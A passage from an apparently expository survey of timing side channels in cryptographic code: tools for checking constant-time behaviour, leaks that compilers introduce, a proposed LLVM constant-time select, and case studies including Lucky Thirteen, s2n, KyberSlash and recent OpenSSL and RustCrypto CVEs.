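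2. A slower taint analysis examines what remains. It combines the program with a simplified copy that records only whether each value is tainted, then uses a program verifier to find out whether taint can reach a given branch or address. This analysis does distinguish between array elements, so it could in principle clear a case like the byte count in Kyber.
3. For anything still in doubt, the tool builds a product program like ct-verif's, with fewer assertions because the earlier steps have already cleared most of the code.

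Cai and colleagues tested CT-Prover on 87 implementations from real libraries. It gave a definite answer for every one and found new leaks in Mbed TLS and BearSSL. They report that it was usually much faster than existing tools, and that ct-verif often failed to prove that constant-time code was constant-time. CT-Prover is far more precise than CT-LLVM, but analyzing 87 chosen programs is a much smaller task than analyzing 43,000 functions without labels.

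Both tools work on intermediate code, but Binsec/Rel, which Daniel, Bardin and Rezk introduced in 2020, analyzes the compiled program using relational symbolic execution. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values and collects the conditions that lead to each path. The relational version follows two runs at once, with the same symbols for public inputs and different ones for secrets. At each branch and memory access, it uses an automatic solver to check whether the two runs could differ.

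A solver can find rare leaks that random testing is likely to miss. For example, if a program takes an extra branch only when its secret equals a constant K, the solver can immediately return K and any other value as a pair of secrets that reveals the leak.

The method is precise because it tracks values rather than taint, so it would also accept a branch on `h - h`. However, it has to follow each path separately, and long loops make the paths long. Cai and colleagues say Binsec/Rel offers bug-finding and bounded verification, so a clean result covers runs only up to a certain depth. That can be enough for a cipher with a fixed number of rounds, but not for code that handles messages of any length.

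One can also translate a compiled program back into intermediate code and run the other tools on it, but the translation can add or remove leaks. Zhang and Barthe mention a translator that turned conditional moves, which don't branch, into branches.

### How a mask becomes a branch

The best reason to analyse compiled code is that compilers add leaks. Trail of Bits, a security company, gives an example in *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* (2025). The following code looks up a secret position in a table. To hide the position, it reads all eight entries and uses a mask to keep only the one it needs:

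```
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
    mask = -(i == secret);               (all ones if equal, else 0)
    result = result | (table[i] & mask);
}
```

A recent version of Clang, with light optimisation, compiles the loop body for ordinary 64-bit PCs into the following instructions, slightly rearranged here:

```
       cmp  rdi, rcx              compare secret with i
       je   FOUND                 jump if they are equal
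       xor  edx, edx              otherwise use 0
       jmp  NEXT                  and skip the table
FOUND: mov  rdx, [rsi + 8*rcx]    read table[i]
NEXT:  or   rax, rdx              result = result | rdx
```

The compiler has removed the mask. The program now reads only the secret entry, so both the branch and the address reveal the secret. The change is correct by the compiler's own standard, because each input still gives the same result.

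Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, trace how LLVM makes this kind of change. An optimisation called InstCombine simplifies the mask arithmetic into a `select` instruction. This is harmless in itself, since the processor-specific part of the compiler can turn `select` into a conditional move. But a later step may replace the conditional move with a jump if that looks faster, for instance because it saves a memory read.

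### How often compilers add leaks

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how common the problem is. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM and seven optimisation levels. This gave 6,608 planned binaries and 44,604 experiments, each testing one algorithm in one binary. They ran each algorithm eight times in an emulator, with different secret keys but the same random numbers, and compared the branches and addresses across runs.

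Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch attributed to the compiler, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access attributed to it. The total of 13,341 issues means little because the same code can appear many times. RSA in HACL* alone accounts for half of them.

The HACL* results are the most interesting because the library's source code has been proved constant-time. One function uses a mask to choose between two values. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced the mask with branches at every optimisation level except the lowest. For some other processors, LLVM kept the code free of branches but used the secret to compute which address to read. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the compiled code.

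Schneider and colleagues found two other patterns. In Botan, the compiler skipped an addition or an XOR when a secret carry was zero. In BoringSSL, it split a complicated condition into two branches, revealing which part of the condition decided the outcome.

The study found leaks in five of the eight libraries, on all six kinds of processor. RISC-V, MIPS and 32-bit x86 did worst, perhaps because developers pay more attention to common processors. It found no leaks in OpenSSL, wolfSSL or Mbed TLS, but this isn't strong evidence that they have none. The study excluded code that uses blinding, which randomises the secret before computing with it, and all three libraries rely on blinding for RSA and the P-256 curve.

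The measurement has errors in both directions. Eight runs can easily miss a leak, and the study didn't check variable-time instructions. On the other hand, to isolate the leaks the compiler introduced, the researchers had to filter out those already in the source, using a list they made by hand. They also didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the leaks.

### Turning off the harmful optimisations

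Geimer and Maurice did not need such a list because they compiled the same source with an old and a new version of each compiler (LLVM 12 and 18, GCC 9 and 13). If only the new binary leaks, the compiler caused the leak. They compared runs on 16 random secrets and matched leaks between binaries by tracing each leak to its line of source code.

LLVM 18, unlike LLVM 12, added leaks to BearSSL's RSA and ECDSA code and to a function from Kyber, but the total number of added leaks was small. GCC rarely broke masks, and added leaks only where the source used the `a ? b : c` operator, which GCC treats internally as a branch.

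The leak in BearSSL's RSA code shows why the problem is hard to fix. Three optimisations could each cause it:

- Loop unswitching moves a test out of a loop if its result is the same in every round, and turns `select` into a branch in the process.
- Vectorisation handles several rounds at once, but x86 has no conditional move for several values, so the compiler used a branch.
- Conditional-move conversion replaces a conditional move with a jump.

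Turning off the first exposed the second, and turning off the second exposed the third. The leak disappeared once all three were off. In the ECDSA code, further optimisations happened to restore the mask after vectorisation.

Compiler options, some of them undocumented, can turn these optimisations off. Doing so removed every leak that LLVM 18 or GCC 13 had added to constant-time code in the test set. With LLVM, BearSSL became 3.3% slower on average and Mbed TLS less than 1% slower, but these differences were small compared with the variation between benchmarks. However, Geimer and Maurice say that other optimisations may also cause leaks. They tested only 64-bit x86 binaries, and Schneider and colleagues found more leaks on less common processors.

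CT-LLVM can take a more cautious approach and report every `select` with a secret condition, whether or not it becomes a branch. In eight of the nine libraries, between 5% and 19% of the analysable functions contained a `select`. Some came from earlier repairs. For example, wolfSSL had fixed its Base64 lookup with a mask, which LLVM turned into a `select`. Zhang and Barthe confirmed that a compiler option could turn that `select` into a branch.

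### A selection instruction for LLVM

Programmers currently protect masks by writing assembly code or by making the source complicated enough to defeat the optimiser, which may stop working with the next compiler version. Trail of Bits proposed a built-in function instead, `__builtin_ct_select(cond, a, b)`. It returns `a` if the condition is true and `b` otherwise, and the compiler must not turn it into a branch. The line in the lookup becomes

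```
result = result | __builtin_ct_select(i == secret, table[i], 0);
```

Clang translates this into a special instruction, `llvm.ct.select`, which ordinary optimisations leave alone. Alexandre (2025) explains in the slides *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* that, on the main processors, LLVM replaces it with real instructions only after the other optimisations have finished. On 64-bit x86, the result is a conditional move that reads `table[i]` whether or not the condition holds.

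The proposal covers only branches. It doesn't make division constant-time or stop a programmer from using a secret as an address, and the programmer has to remember to use it. Eli Friedman, an LLVM developer, objected that the compiler does not represent which values need protection, so it could still introduce a leak wherever the program uses the value next. He suggested a new type for secret values that would permit only safe operations. The maintainer of PuTTY, a program for secure remote logins, also wanted secret labels, so that a careless branch in the source would cause a compile error. Others replied that cryptographers now put up with all of these problems and would gladly accept a fix for 99% of them. A secret type would give a better guarantee, but it would take far more work and would need a safe selection operation anyway.

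Constant-time protection remains weaker on unusual processors. Trail of Bits first planned to make compilation fail on any processor without specific support, then switched to a general version that uses masks. It acknowledged that LLVM may still turn some of these masks into branches on targets such as RISC-V, where Schneider and colleagues found many leaks. In *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, Trail of Bits reports that code stayed constant-time in early tests at every optimisation level tried, but doesn't say how many programs or processors it tested.

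Programmers probably can't use `__builtin_ct_select` in a standard release yet. Friedman (2025) was still sceptical of the approach when reviewing the Clang patch, *[ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*. On May 15, 2026, Arsenault (2026) pointed out a missing test in the same patch. A week later, Alexandre (2026) uploaded another revision of *[ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64*. The LLVM 23 release notes don't mention the new instruction.

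### Compilers proved to preserve constant time

A proof about a compiler covers every program it compiles, not just the selections that the programmer has marked. The Jasmin and Bedrock2 compilers have such proofs, but programmers must write in those languages to use them. For C, Barthe, Blazy and colleagues extended CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and proved in 2019 that the extended compiler preserves constant time.

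A proof of this kind rules out Clang's change to the table lookup, because that change makes the compiled program's log depend on the secret when the source program's log doesn't. A compiler with such a proof has to omit or restrict such optimisations.

The guarantee also depends on the source code being constant-time. HACL* has a proof of this, so a compiler proved to preserve the property could extend the guarantee to the binary if both proofs used compatible leakage models. If a library has no such proof, the compiler would preserve any leaks in its source code.

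Few people use these compilers. Geimer and Maurice say that the compilers support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM, and Schneider and colleagues say the same. Linux distributions build their cryptographic packages with the mainstream compilers. Schneider and colleagues suggest that developers could instead analyse each binary and distribute only those that pass. But developers would have to repeat the analysis for every processor and every release, and the result wouldn't apply to binaries that users compile from source themselves.

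## Evidence from running the code

A tool that runs the compiled program doesn't have to predict what the compiler will do to a mask, but its evidence comes only from the inputs tested. Some tools follow secret data through a single run, others record several runs and compare them, and others measure how long runs take.

### Treating secrets as uninitialised memory

Valgrind runs other programs under supervision. Its memcheck tool looks for mistakes with uninitialised memory, which is memory the program has not yet stored anything in. For every bit of data, memcheck keeps an extra bit that records whether the data bit is defined, meaning that the program has given it a value. The program may copy undefined data or do arithmetic with it, and memcheck then treats the result as undefined too. Memcheck reports an error only when the program branches on undefined data or uses it as an address.

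Constant-time code must not do either of these things with a secret. Adam Langley noticed that memcheck's checks matched this rule and described a patch called ctgrind in an ImperialViolet blog post, *Checking that functions are constant time with Valgrind* (2010). The patch lets a programmer mark a secret as undefined, which turns memcheck into a taint tracker.

Langley's example compares two 16-byte authentication codes and stops at the first mismatch, like the early-stopping PIN check. The two codes were identical in the test run, so the loop ran to the end and returned the right answer. Memcheck still reported a conditional jump that depended on an uninitialised value, and gave the line number. Langley also tested an OpenSSL function with "consttime" in its name and found that it used a memory address that depended on a secret. According to a comment above it, the function was meant only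 to keep such dependence to a minimum.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that no single run can reveal a leak. Memcheck tests a stricter rule than noninterference, namely that no branch or address in this run uses anything computed from a secret. One run can break that rule by itself. Usually this means that some other secret would have produced a different log, but there are exceptions. Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, give this one, simplified from a signature scheme called RYDE:

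```
acc = secret | 1;
if (acc == 0) rank = 0; else rank = 1;
```

The last bit of `acc` is always 1, so `acc` is never zero and every run takes the same branch. TIMECOP, a modern version of ctgrind, raised an alarm about the original code. Adjonyo and colleagues checked the alarm by hand and thought it was right, and RYDE's developers agreed. A more precise tool then showed that the alarm was false.

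If memcheck follows every dependency and reports nothing for some public input, that one run covers every secret for that input. Public data alone determined every branch and address in the run, so any other secret would have sent the program down the same path and produced the same log. Memcheck can also catch the leak that occurs for only a single 64-bit value, because the program has to branch on the secret to test for that value, and memcheck reports the branch. Random pairs of runs would almost certainly miss this leak.

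Other public inputs remain untested, so memcheck can't report a leak in code that handles only messages of an unusual length until someone tests such a message. Langley thought this was tolerable for cryptography, where a typical input often runs every instruction. The argument also fails if the programmer declares a value public too early. Ordinary memcheck doesn't check for instructions whose duration varies, but Adjonyo and colleagues mention a recent extension of TIMECOP that does.

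Ctgrind no longer works with current versions of Valgrind, according to CRoCS MUNI, a research group that catalogues constant-time tools. It isn't needed any more, because Valgrind now has its own commands for marking memory as defined or undefined. BoringSSL's *Add start of infrastructure for checking constant-time properties* uses them to define one marker for secrets and another for declassified data, neither of which does anything in an ordinary build.

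Most of the remaining work is deciding what is secret. quantica's *Verification methodology*, which describes how a post-quantum cryptography library is tested, explains that the developers mark only part of each private key as secret, because the standard formats also store public data there. If they consider an alarm harmless, they add it to a suppression file with a written reason. For example, they suppress alarms from ML-DSA signing where the code branches on values that later appear in the signature anyway. They also keep a small program with a deliberate leak to check that the alarm still works.

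### Comparing recorded runs

A tool can also compare the logs of runs that differ only in their secrets, as Schneider and colleagues did to find leaks that compilers add. This comparison raises no false alarms under the tool's leakage model if the tester holds everything else fixed, including random numbers.

Wichelmann and colleagues published Microwalk, a well-known tool of this type, in 2018. It runs a compiled program on many inputs, records the branches and memory addresses, and estimates how much information they reveal about the input. It would correctly accept the code from RYDE, since the logs never differ. But it can miss a leak that only rare secrets trigger, whereas memcheck would report the branch whatever the secret is.

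*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang et al., 2026) records much less. It counts the executed instructions in each of 13 classes, such as integer loads or slow floating-point arithmetic, and reports a violation if any count differs between two runs. A fuzzer, which generates test inputs by randomly altering existing ones, supplies the secrets. The tool gave the right verdict on all 22 examples with known answers, using at most five runs per example.

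The leaks in the two examples that Njungle and colleagues describe in detail are easy to detect, because nearly any two inputs expose them. When they compiled an early-stopping password check with GCC and no optimisation, it performed 242 loads on one input and 153 on another. The repaired version performed 259 loads on both. The two runs of the original version can't strictly demonstrate a leak, because they kept the password as "secret" and changed the guess from "secret" to "secure". The guess is public, and changing it also changes the program's answer.

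Constant-time code must have equal totals, but a lot of leaky code has them too, because the totals don't show the order of the instructions or the addresses they use. For example, DALC-CT would accept the array-copying function that writes to secret-dependent addresses, because it has no secret-dependent branches and executes the same instructions for every secret. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture cache effects.

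### Dudect and the t-test

Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017), introduced dudect, a timing test that takes about 300 lines of C. It needs no leakage model, because it measures the code on the processor where the code will run. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two classes of secret input. Commonly, one class uses the same fixed secret every time, and the other uses a new random secret for each run.
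2. Run the program many times, switching between the classes at random, and time each run. The random order prevents slow changes in the machine from affecting one class more than the other.
3. Calculate Welch's t statistic from the two sets of times.
4. Report a leak if t is above a threshold, in either direction. Otherwise, keep measuring.

Welch's statistic is

**t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s²ₓ/nₓ + s²ᵧ/nᵧ)**

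where x̄ and ȳ are the average times of the two classes, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are their variances, and nₓ and nᵧ are the numbers of measurements. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the averages would vary by chance. A common threshold is 4.5, which quantica's documentation equates with a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 if the averages are really equal.

Take the early-stopping PIN check with the guess 5000, and suppose each round of the loop takes nine processor cycles. For the fixed class, let the stored PIN be 5271, so that the loop runs for two rounds, or 18 cycles. With a random PIN, it runs for 1.11 rounds on average, or about 10 cycles. The difference is 8 cycles. If noise from the rest of the machine gives each class a standard deviation of 200 cycles, the results on average will be:

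| Measurements per class | Denominator | t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 40,000 | 1.41 | 5.7 |
| 160,000 | 0.71 | 11.3 |

Quadrupling the number of measurements doubles t, so with enough measurements a tester can detect a difference much smaller than the noise. The number needed depends heavily on the choice of classes. If the fixed PIN were 8271, the loop would stop after one round, the averages would differ by only one cycle, and the tester would need 64 times as many measurements to get the same t.

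In dudect's documentation, Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede say that a value above 5 very likely means a leak, and the tool prints "Probably not constant time" above 10. A comparison based on C's standard `memcmp` reached 1,271 after 370,000 measurements, while a constant-time comparison stayed below 3 for 70 million measurements.

### False alarms and missed leaks

Real timing data is messier than this example. For *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels* (2024), Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues wrote test programs with known timing behaviour and ran several statistical tools on each a thousand times. In some tests the two classes had identical timing, so every alarm was false. In others, one class took about 1% longer.

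| Tool | False alarms, 15,000 measurements | False alarms, 500,000 measurements | 1% leak found, 30,000 measurements | 1% leak found, 500,000 measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain t-test | 27.6% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| Mona | 40.8% | 0% | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| dudect | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 50.9% |
| RTLF | 9.2% | 2.7% | 22.6% | 97.5% |

To avoid false alarms, dudect reports a leak only if at least one of its 102 t-tests gives a t-statistic above ten. Most of these tests exclude the slowest measurements. With 30,000 measurements, dudect therefore misses the 1% leak almost every time.

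RTLF, Dunsche and colleagues' own tool, derives its thresholds from the data. It compares the two classes at the nine deciles of their distributions, from 10% to 90%. To estimate the noise, it draws two random samples from the same class and compares them, repeating this 10,000 times. It then sets a threshold at each decile that noise alone exceeds only 1% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 9%, whatever the shape of the noise, and a user can choose a stricter limit.

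This calculation assumes that the measurements are independent, but they often aren't, because each run changes the cache contents and so affects the next. RTLF reported a leak in Mbed TLS that nobody could find in the code. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found strong correlation between measurements, which probably caused the false alarm. The paper's tool, also called SILENT, draws blocks of consecutive measurements instead of single ones, so that the samples keep this correlation.

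SILENT also lets the user set a limit below which timing differences are considered too small to matter. Without such a limit, a test given enough measurements will eventually report even a harmless difference or a slight bias in the measuring equipment. Choosing the limit is hard, though. Dunsche and colleagues cite an estimate that differences below 100 nanoseconds are unexploitable, but another researcher argues that a single clock cycle, a few hundred times less, can be detectable over a local network. Dunsche and colleagues tried both limits on KyberSlash, a leak of around 20 cycles caused by divisions in Kyber software. SILENT reported the leak with the one-cycle limit but not with the 100-nanosecond limit.

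None of these tools limits the rate of missed leaks in the same way. Two distributions can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so for any number of measurements there is a leak too small to detect.

Passing a timing test is therefore weak evidence of security. Reparaz and colleagues answer "Absolutely not" to the question of whether code that passes is really constant-time. The test covers two classes of input, on one machine, with one compiler setting. One of their example programs ran in variable time on a 2019 MacBook without optimisation, but showed no leak after a few million measurements with optimisation turned on.

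Timing measurements can also miss a leak completely. CRoCS MUNI points out that dudect can't detect different branches that take the same total time, so the half-repaired PIN check with its "right" and "wrong" counters could pass.

Measuring execution time is still useful because a processor may leak information in a way that the leakage model omits. For example, a timing test might detect a multiplication that takes longer for some numbers, which Memcheck can't do.

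### Four tools on the same signature schemes

NIST, the US standards agency, is running a competition for digital signature schemes that resist quantum computers. Adjonyo and colleagues ran four tools on 302 variants of 15 schemes from the competition: TIMECOP, dudect, RTLF and a later version of Binsec/Rel, the symbolic execution tool that follows two runs at once. They tested the signing function and treated only the private key as secret. For Binsec/Rel they marked just one byte of the key, because they were trying to find leaks rather than prove there were none.

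TIMECOP and Binsec/Rel give the clearest comparison, because both report the place where a leak occurs:

| | TIMECOP | Binsec/Rel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct alarms in the compiled code | 10,247 | 598 |
| Alarms checked by hand | 76 | 24 |
| False alarms among those checked | 67.1% | 0% |

In the hand-checked sample, TIMECOP found every secret-dependent branch and address that Binsec/Rel found, plus 13 more places in the source code. Binsec/Rel did not reach any of those 13 because it ran out of memory or hit the 30-minute limit first. In code that both tools examined, they agreed on the real branch and address leaks but disagreed about false alarms like the one in RYDE. In another false alarm, a loop ran ⌈log₂ x⌉ times for a secret-dependent x, but x was always between 4,352 and 4,607, so the loop always ran 13 times. Binsec/Rel also checks the operands of multiplications and divisions,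 which TIMECOP did not check, and found leaks there.

Adjonyo and colleagues recommend checking Binsec/Rel's alarms first, then TIMECOP's alarms in the code that Binsec/Rel didn't reach. This seems sensible, since two out of three TIMECOP alarms waste the reader's time, but ignoring them all would miss about half of the leaky branches and addresses in the sample.

The timing tools were less useful here. They report one result for the whole signing function, so nobody could check whether an alarm was correct. Adjonyo and colleagues took 210,000 measurements and sorted the random keys into two classes by the value of one bit, trying bits near the beginning, middle and end of the key. This test can easily miss a leak that depends on other bits. Dudect raised no alarm for any version of the schemes LESS and Mirath, although the developers of both later fixed secret-dependent memory accesses that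 the other tools had found.

Adjonyo and colleagues reported 26 issues to the developers, who fixed five and acknowledged ten others without fixing them. Nine turned out not to be exploitable, often because the code was rejecting random numbers that it never used again, and the last two had received no answer. One of the fixed issues was in Preon, which included an old AES implementation that used secret bytes as table indices. Sorting the alarms took a lot of work because none of the schemes stated where in the computation a value stops being secret.

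*CT-KAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines similar tools in a screening platform for post-quantum code written in C. The platform first checks that the program gives the right outputs for a set of standard inputs. It then runs memcheck, repeats checks across compilers and optimisation levels, scans the assembly code, and can also run dudect. It reduces the results to one of nine verdicts, and Lee, Kim and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof.

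| Code tested | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| ML-KEM | robust |
| A reproduction of KyberSlash | risk from a variable-time instruction |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | variable time, accepted |
| Falcon-512 | needs further analysis |

Two of these four verdicts involve human judgement. Someone had to decide that ML-DSA's variable running time is acceptable, and someone still has to examine Falcon. A plain pass or fail from the individual tools would not have shown this. Quantica's developers, for example, expect ML-DSA signing to fail dudect because the algorithm repeats a step a varying number of times. They argue that the number of repetitions depends on the message and not on the key, a distinction dudect cannot make.

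### Approximate guarantees with stated confidence

Testing can't establish that runs are exactly equal, but it can support the claim that they are approximately equal, with a stated level of confidence. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) provides a logic for such claims and a tool, SVHyper, that checks them by sampling. The logic uses the minimum, maximum or average of some quantity over traces where HyperLTL uses "for all traces" and "there exists a trace". SVHyper returns an estimate that is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

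To estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, the number of runs needed is

**N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).**

For 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.02, this gives 4,612 runs. To check whether a program prints a certain message equally often under two given secrets, we estimate both probabilities and subtract. The errors can add up, so each estimate gets half the tolerance and half the permitted chance of failure, which raises the number of runs to about 22,000 per secret. If the two estimates are equal, we can say with 95% confidence that the probabilities differ by at most 0.02.

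That covers only two chosen secrets. To find the worst case over all secrets, SVHyper fits a curve to the largest values in its sample and extrapolates to the maximum. The stated confidence depends on the assumption that the largest values follow a curve of this type.

SVHyper's estimates were accurate in Ahmadian and Torfah's experiments, but it needed many sampled runs. In one experiment, it estimated an attacker's chance of guessing a password with the best single guess. With 10,000 possible passwords, it took 17 million samples and 142 seconds to produce an estimate of 0.188, compared with a true value of 0.185. In a simulated power-consumption attack on a 16-bit register, it needed 341 million samples and 23 minutes.

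SVHyper can still miss rare leaks. On some systems where violations seldom occur, it reported that the property held, while the model checker MCHyper correctly reported that it didn't. A smaller tolerance ε helps, but the number of runs grows with 1/ε². With a tolerance of one in a million, the formula requires almost two trillion runs. An exhaustive test of a four-digit PIN would take far fewer.

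### Who uses these tools

Most developers of cryptographic libraries don't regularly use any of these tools. Dunsche and colleagues report that over 60% of participants in a 2022 study by Jancar and colleagues said they used no tool at all, and that many complained the tools were hard to use or unmaintained. Ctgrind's patches, for example, are outdated. Participants also objected to the false positives and limited guarantees of statistical tests.

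The same study covered 20 libraries. Dunsche and colleagues cite its finding that the developers of two libraries considered side-channel attacks out of scope, and those of another ten made only a best effort to prevent them. The developers of five did only manual statistical timing tests.

In 2024, Fourné and colleagues looked more closely at usability by asking 24 graduate students to try six tools on tasks similar to those of a library developer. None of the tools did well, and usability problems often prevented the students from using them effectively. The researchers recommended better documentation, simpler installation, easily adapted examples, clearer output and fewer required changes to the code being tested.

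## Leaks found in released libraries and processors

Researchers keep finding timing leaks in cryptographic software that experts have already reviewed and tested. Some leaks occur because the code violates the rules of its leakage model, for instance by branching on a private key. A tool that applied those rules to the right code would have found them. Others occur in code that follows the rules, because the processor leaks information that the model omits. A proof that such code is constant-time is still correct under the model, but it doesn't rule out these leaks.

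### Lucky Thirteen

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, long relied on an encryption mode called CBC. In this mode, the sender attaches an authentication code to the message, adds padding to fill a whole number of blocks, with the last byte giving the padding length, and encrypts everything. The receiver decrypts the record, removes the padding, and hashes what remains to check the authentication code. The hash function processes 64 bytes at a time, so a record with more padding may need one fewer step. The receiver then rejects a bad record slightly sooner.

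In February 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson published Lucky Thirteen, an attack based on this difference. According to ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), such an attack depends on detecting that the padding was valid even when the authentication check then fails. With enough of these results, an attacker can decrypt the text. AlFardan and Paterson demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL and GnuTLS.

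The designers of TLS 1.2 mentioned the leak in 2008 but believed it was too small to exploit. Memcheck could have reported it by 2010 if a developer had marked the decrypted record as secret, because the amount of hashing depended on the padding.

OpenSSL's developers rewrote the code so that it computes the authentication code even if the padding is invalid, and always performs the same number of hashing steps. In *Verifiable side-channel security of cryptographic implementations*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues wrote C code with the same countermeasures and proved the compiled version secure against an observer who sees every branch and memory address. They didn't verify OpenSSL's own code because its style made verification too difficult.

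### Two flawed defences in s2n

Amazon released s2n, a small TLS library, in June 2015. It had about 6,000 lines of code, compared with 70,000 for TLS in OpenSSL, and had undergone three external security evaluations. Albrecht and Paterson showed in *Lucky Microseconds* that it was still vulnerable to an attack like Lucky Thirteen. They pointed out in a talk that OpenSSL's countermeasures against Lucky Thirteen alone had taken 500 lines.

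AWS explains that the library kept the timing difference small and added a random delay of up to ten seconds after any error. But the code didn't balance the hashing properly, and the delays came in steps so coarse that an attacker could filter them out. Amazon improved both defences.

The improved code had a new bug, which Almeida and colleagues reported on September 4, 2015. The library still branched on the padding length, but ran a dummy hashing step whenever the padding made a real one unnecessary. Because of an off-by-one error, it also ran the dummy step for four padding lengths that didn't need it. The leak was about as large as the one in Lucky Thirteen. The complete library was probably still safe, because the improved random delays hid the timing difference, but a program that used the decryption code without those delays was vulnerable.

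This bug existed for at most about two months, but Amazon's unit tests missed it, even though some were written specifically to catch timing leaks. In a long record, the last byte can encode any of 256 padding lengths. Comparing two randomly chosen lengths would expose the bug with probability 2 × 4/256 × 252/256, or about 3%. Counting the hashing steps for all 256 lengths would certainly have exposed it.

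A constant-time checker would have rejected the code with or without the bug, because both versions branch on the padding length. Rejecting even the correct version would be justified, as Ronen, Paterson and Shamir show in *Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure*. They attacked fully patched versions of s2n, GnuTLS, Mbed TLS and wolfSSL by observing the cache. The developers of all four had tried to balance running times, as in the PIN check with two counters, instead of removing the dependence on secrets.

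### KyberSlash and division

The official reference code for Kyber avoided secret-dependent branches and addresses, but it divided secret numbers by the constant 3,329. One such line, slightly simplified, was

```
t = ((2*t + 1664) / 3329) & 1;
```

A division in Kyber's decryption code converts a number `t` between 0 and 3,328 into one bit of the message. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) measured how long processors take to do this division. An Arm Cortex-A55 takes three clock cycles if the numerator is below 8,192 and four if it is slightly larger. The extra cycle reveals that `t` was at least 3,264.

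The code had a similar leak in the step where the receiver re-encrypts the decrypted message to check that the ciphertext was valid. An attacker who can submit ciphertexts and time the responses can use either leak to recover the private key. Bernstein and colleagues recovered the key in all ten attempts with each leak. The first attack took two to four hours on a Raspberry Pi 2, and the second took about four minutes on a small Arm microcontroller.

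A programmer who inspected the compiled code might well have found no division in it. Compilers usually replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift, which are faster. For example, if n is below 100, then n/10 and 103n/1024 are equal after rounding down, and a processor can divide by 1024 by shifting the bits. But GCC generally keeps the division when developers ask it to minimize code size, as they often do for small devices.

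NIST chose Kyber for standardisation in July 2022 after years of evaluation that included research on its side channels, but the divisions stayed in the reference code until December 2023. Researchers found the first leak while verifying a Rust implementation in F*, the language behind HACL*. Its secret integers don't allow division, so the type checker flagged the line immediately.

The type checker missed the second leak, also a division, because the researchers had declared all ciphertexts public, including the one that the receiver recomputes, which is not public. When they corrected the label, the type checker flagged this division too.

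Ordinary memcheck would have missed both leaks. Bernstein and colleagues modified it to report division on secret data, and the modified version found all the KyberSlash divisions in code compiled for small size. They also ran it on 1,283 implementations designed to avoid secret-dependent branches and addresses, plus four implementations of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. This took 87 minutes on a 128-core machine. It reported divisions only in New Hope, and only when GCC optimised for size.

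The Kyber team replaced the divisions with explicit multiplications, and at least twelve other libraries applied patches. The original code was designed to obey the leakage model that covers only branches and memory addresses, but the compiled code violated the stricter model whenever it contained a division instruction.

### The same mistake in RustCrypto

Two years after KyberSlash, a similar flaw, CVE-2026-22705, turned up in RustCrypto's implementation of ML-DSA. Project Eleven explains that ML-DSA signing repeatedly splits numbers into a high part and a low part. RustCrypto's code did this with an ordinary division, and some of the numbers came from the private key. RustSec's *Timing side-channel in ML-DSA decomposition* (December 12, 2025) warns that an attacker with precise timings could extract information about the key, but doesn't report an actual attack.

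A tool that searches compiled code for variable-time instructions found the division, and the developers replaced it with a multiplication and a shift. Velvindron (2026) raised the flaw on a mailing list in *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705*. Tony Arcieri, one of the library's maintainers, explained there that after KyberSlash, the developers of Clippy, a popular checker for Rust code, had already added a rule against division at RustCrypto's request. The rule didn't catch this line, possibly because the project had configured exceptions to it.

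Some people on the list blamed the compiler. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, replied that the same line would take variable time in any language and with any compiler. That is slightly too strong, because compilers often remove a division by a constant. However, Pornin warned in the same discussion that nobody should rely on them to do so.

Valsorda had recently reported a similar leak in BoringSSL, which already used memcheck to look for secret-dependent operations. Matthias Kannwischer runs the modified memcheck on mlkem-native and its ML-DSA counterpart, across 242 combinations of platform, compiler and options. By January 2026, Valgrind's developers hadn't accepted the modification, so most projects that used memcheck to find such leaks still weren't checking division.

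### Two leaks in one OpenSSL file

OpenSSL also implements SM2, a Chinese standard for signatures and encryption. OpenSSL (2025) announced on September 30 that its SM2 signature code for 64-bit Arm processors had a timing leak, CVE-2025-9231, which could reveal the private key to a remote attacker. The reporter had measured a timing signal but had not tried to recover a key over a network. OpenSSL rated the severity moderate, partly because it doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in TLS.

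The leak was in modular inversion, which finds the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by a given number and divided by a fixed modulus. A version written for speed repeatedly halved and subtracted numbers until one of them reached 1. The secret determined which steps it took and how many. Fort (2025) reports in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* that this code had been in releases for about two years. Mraz (2025) fixes the leak in *File openssl-CVE-2025-9231.patch of Package openssl-3* by changing three lines so that SM2 uses constant-time inversion.

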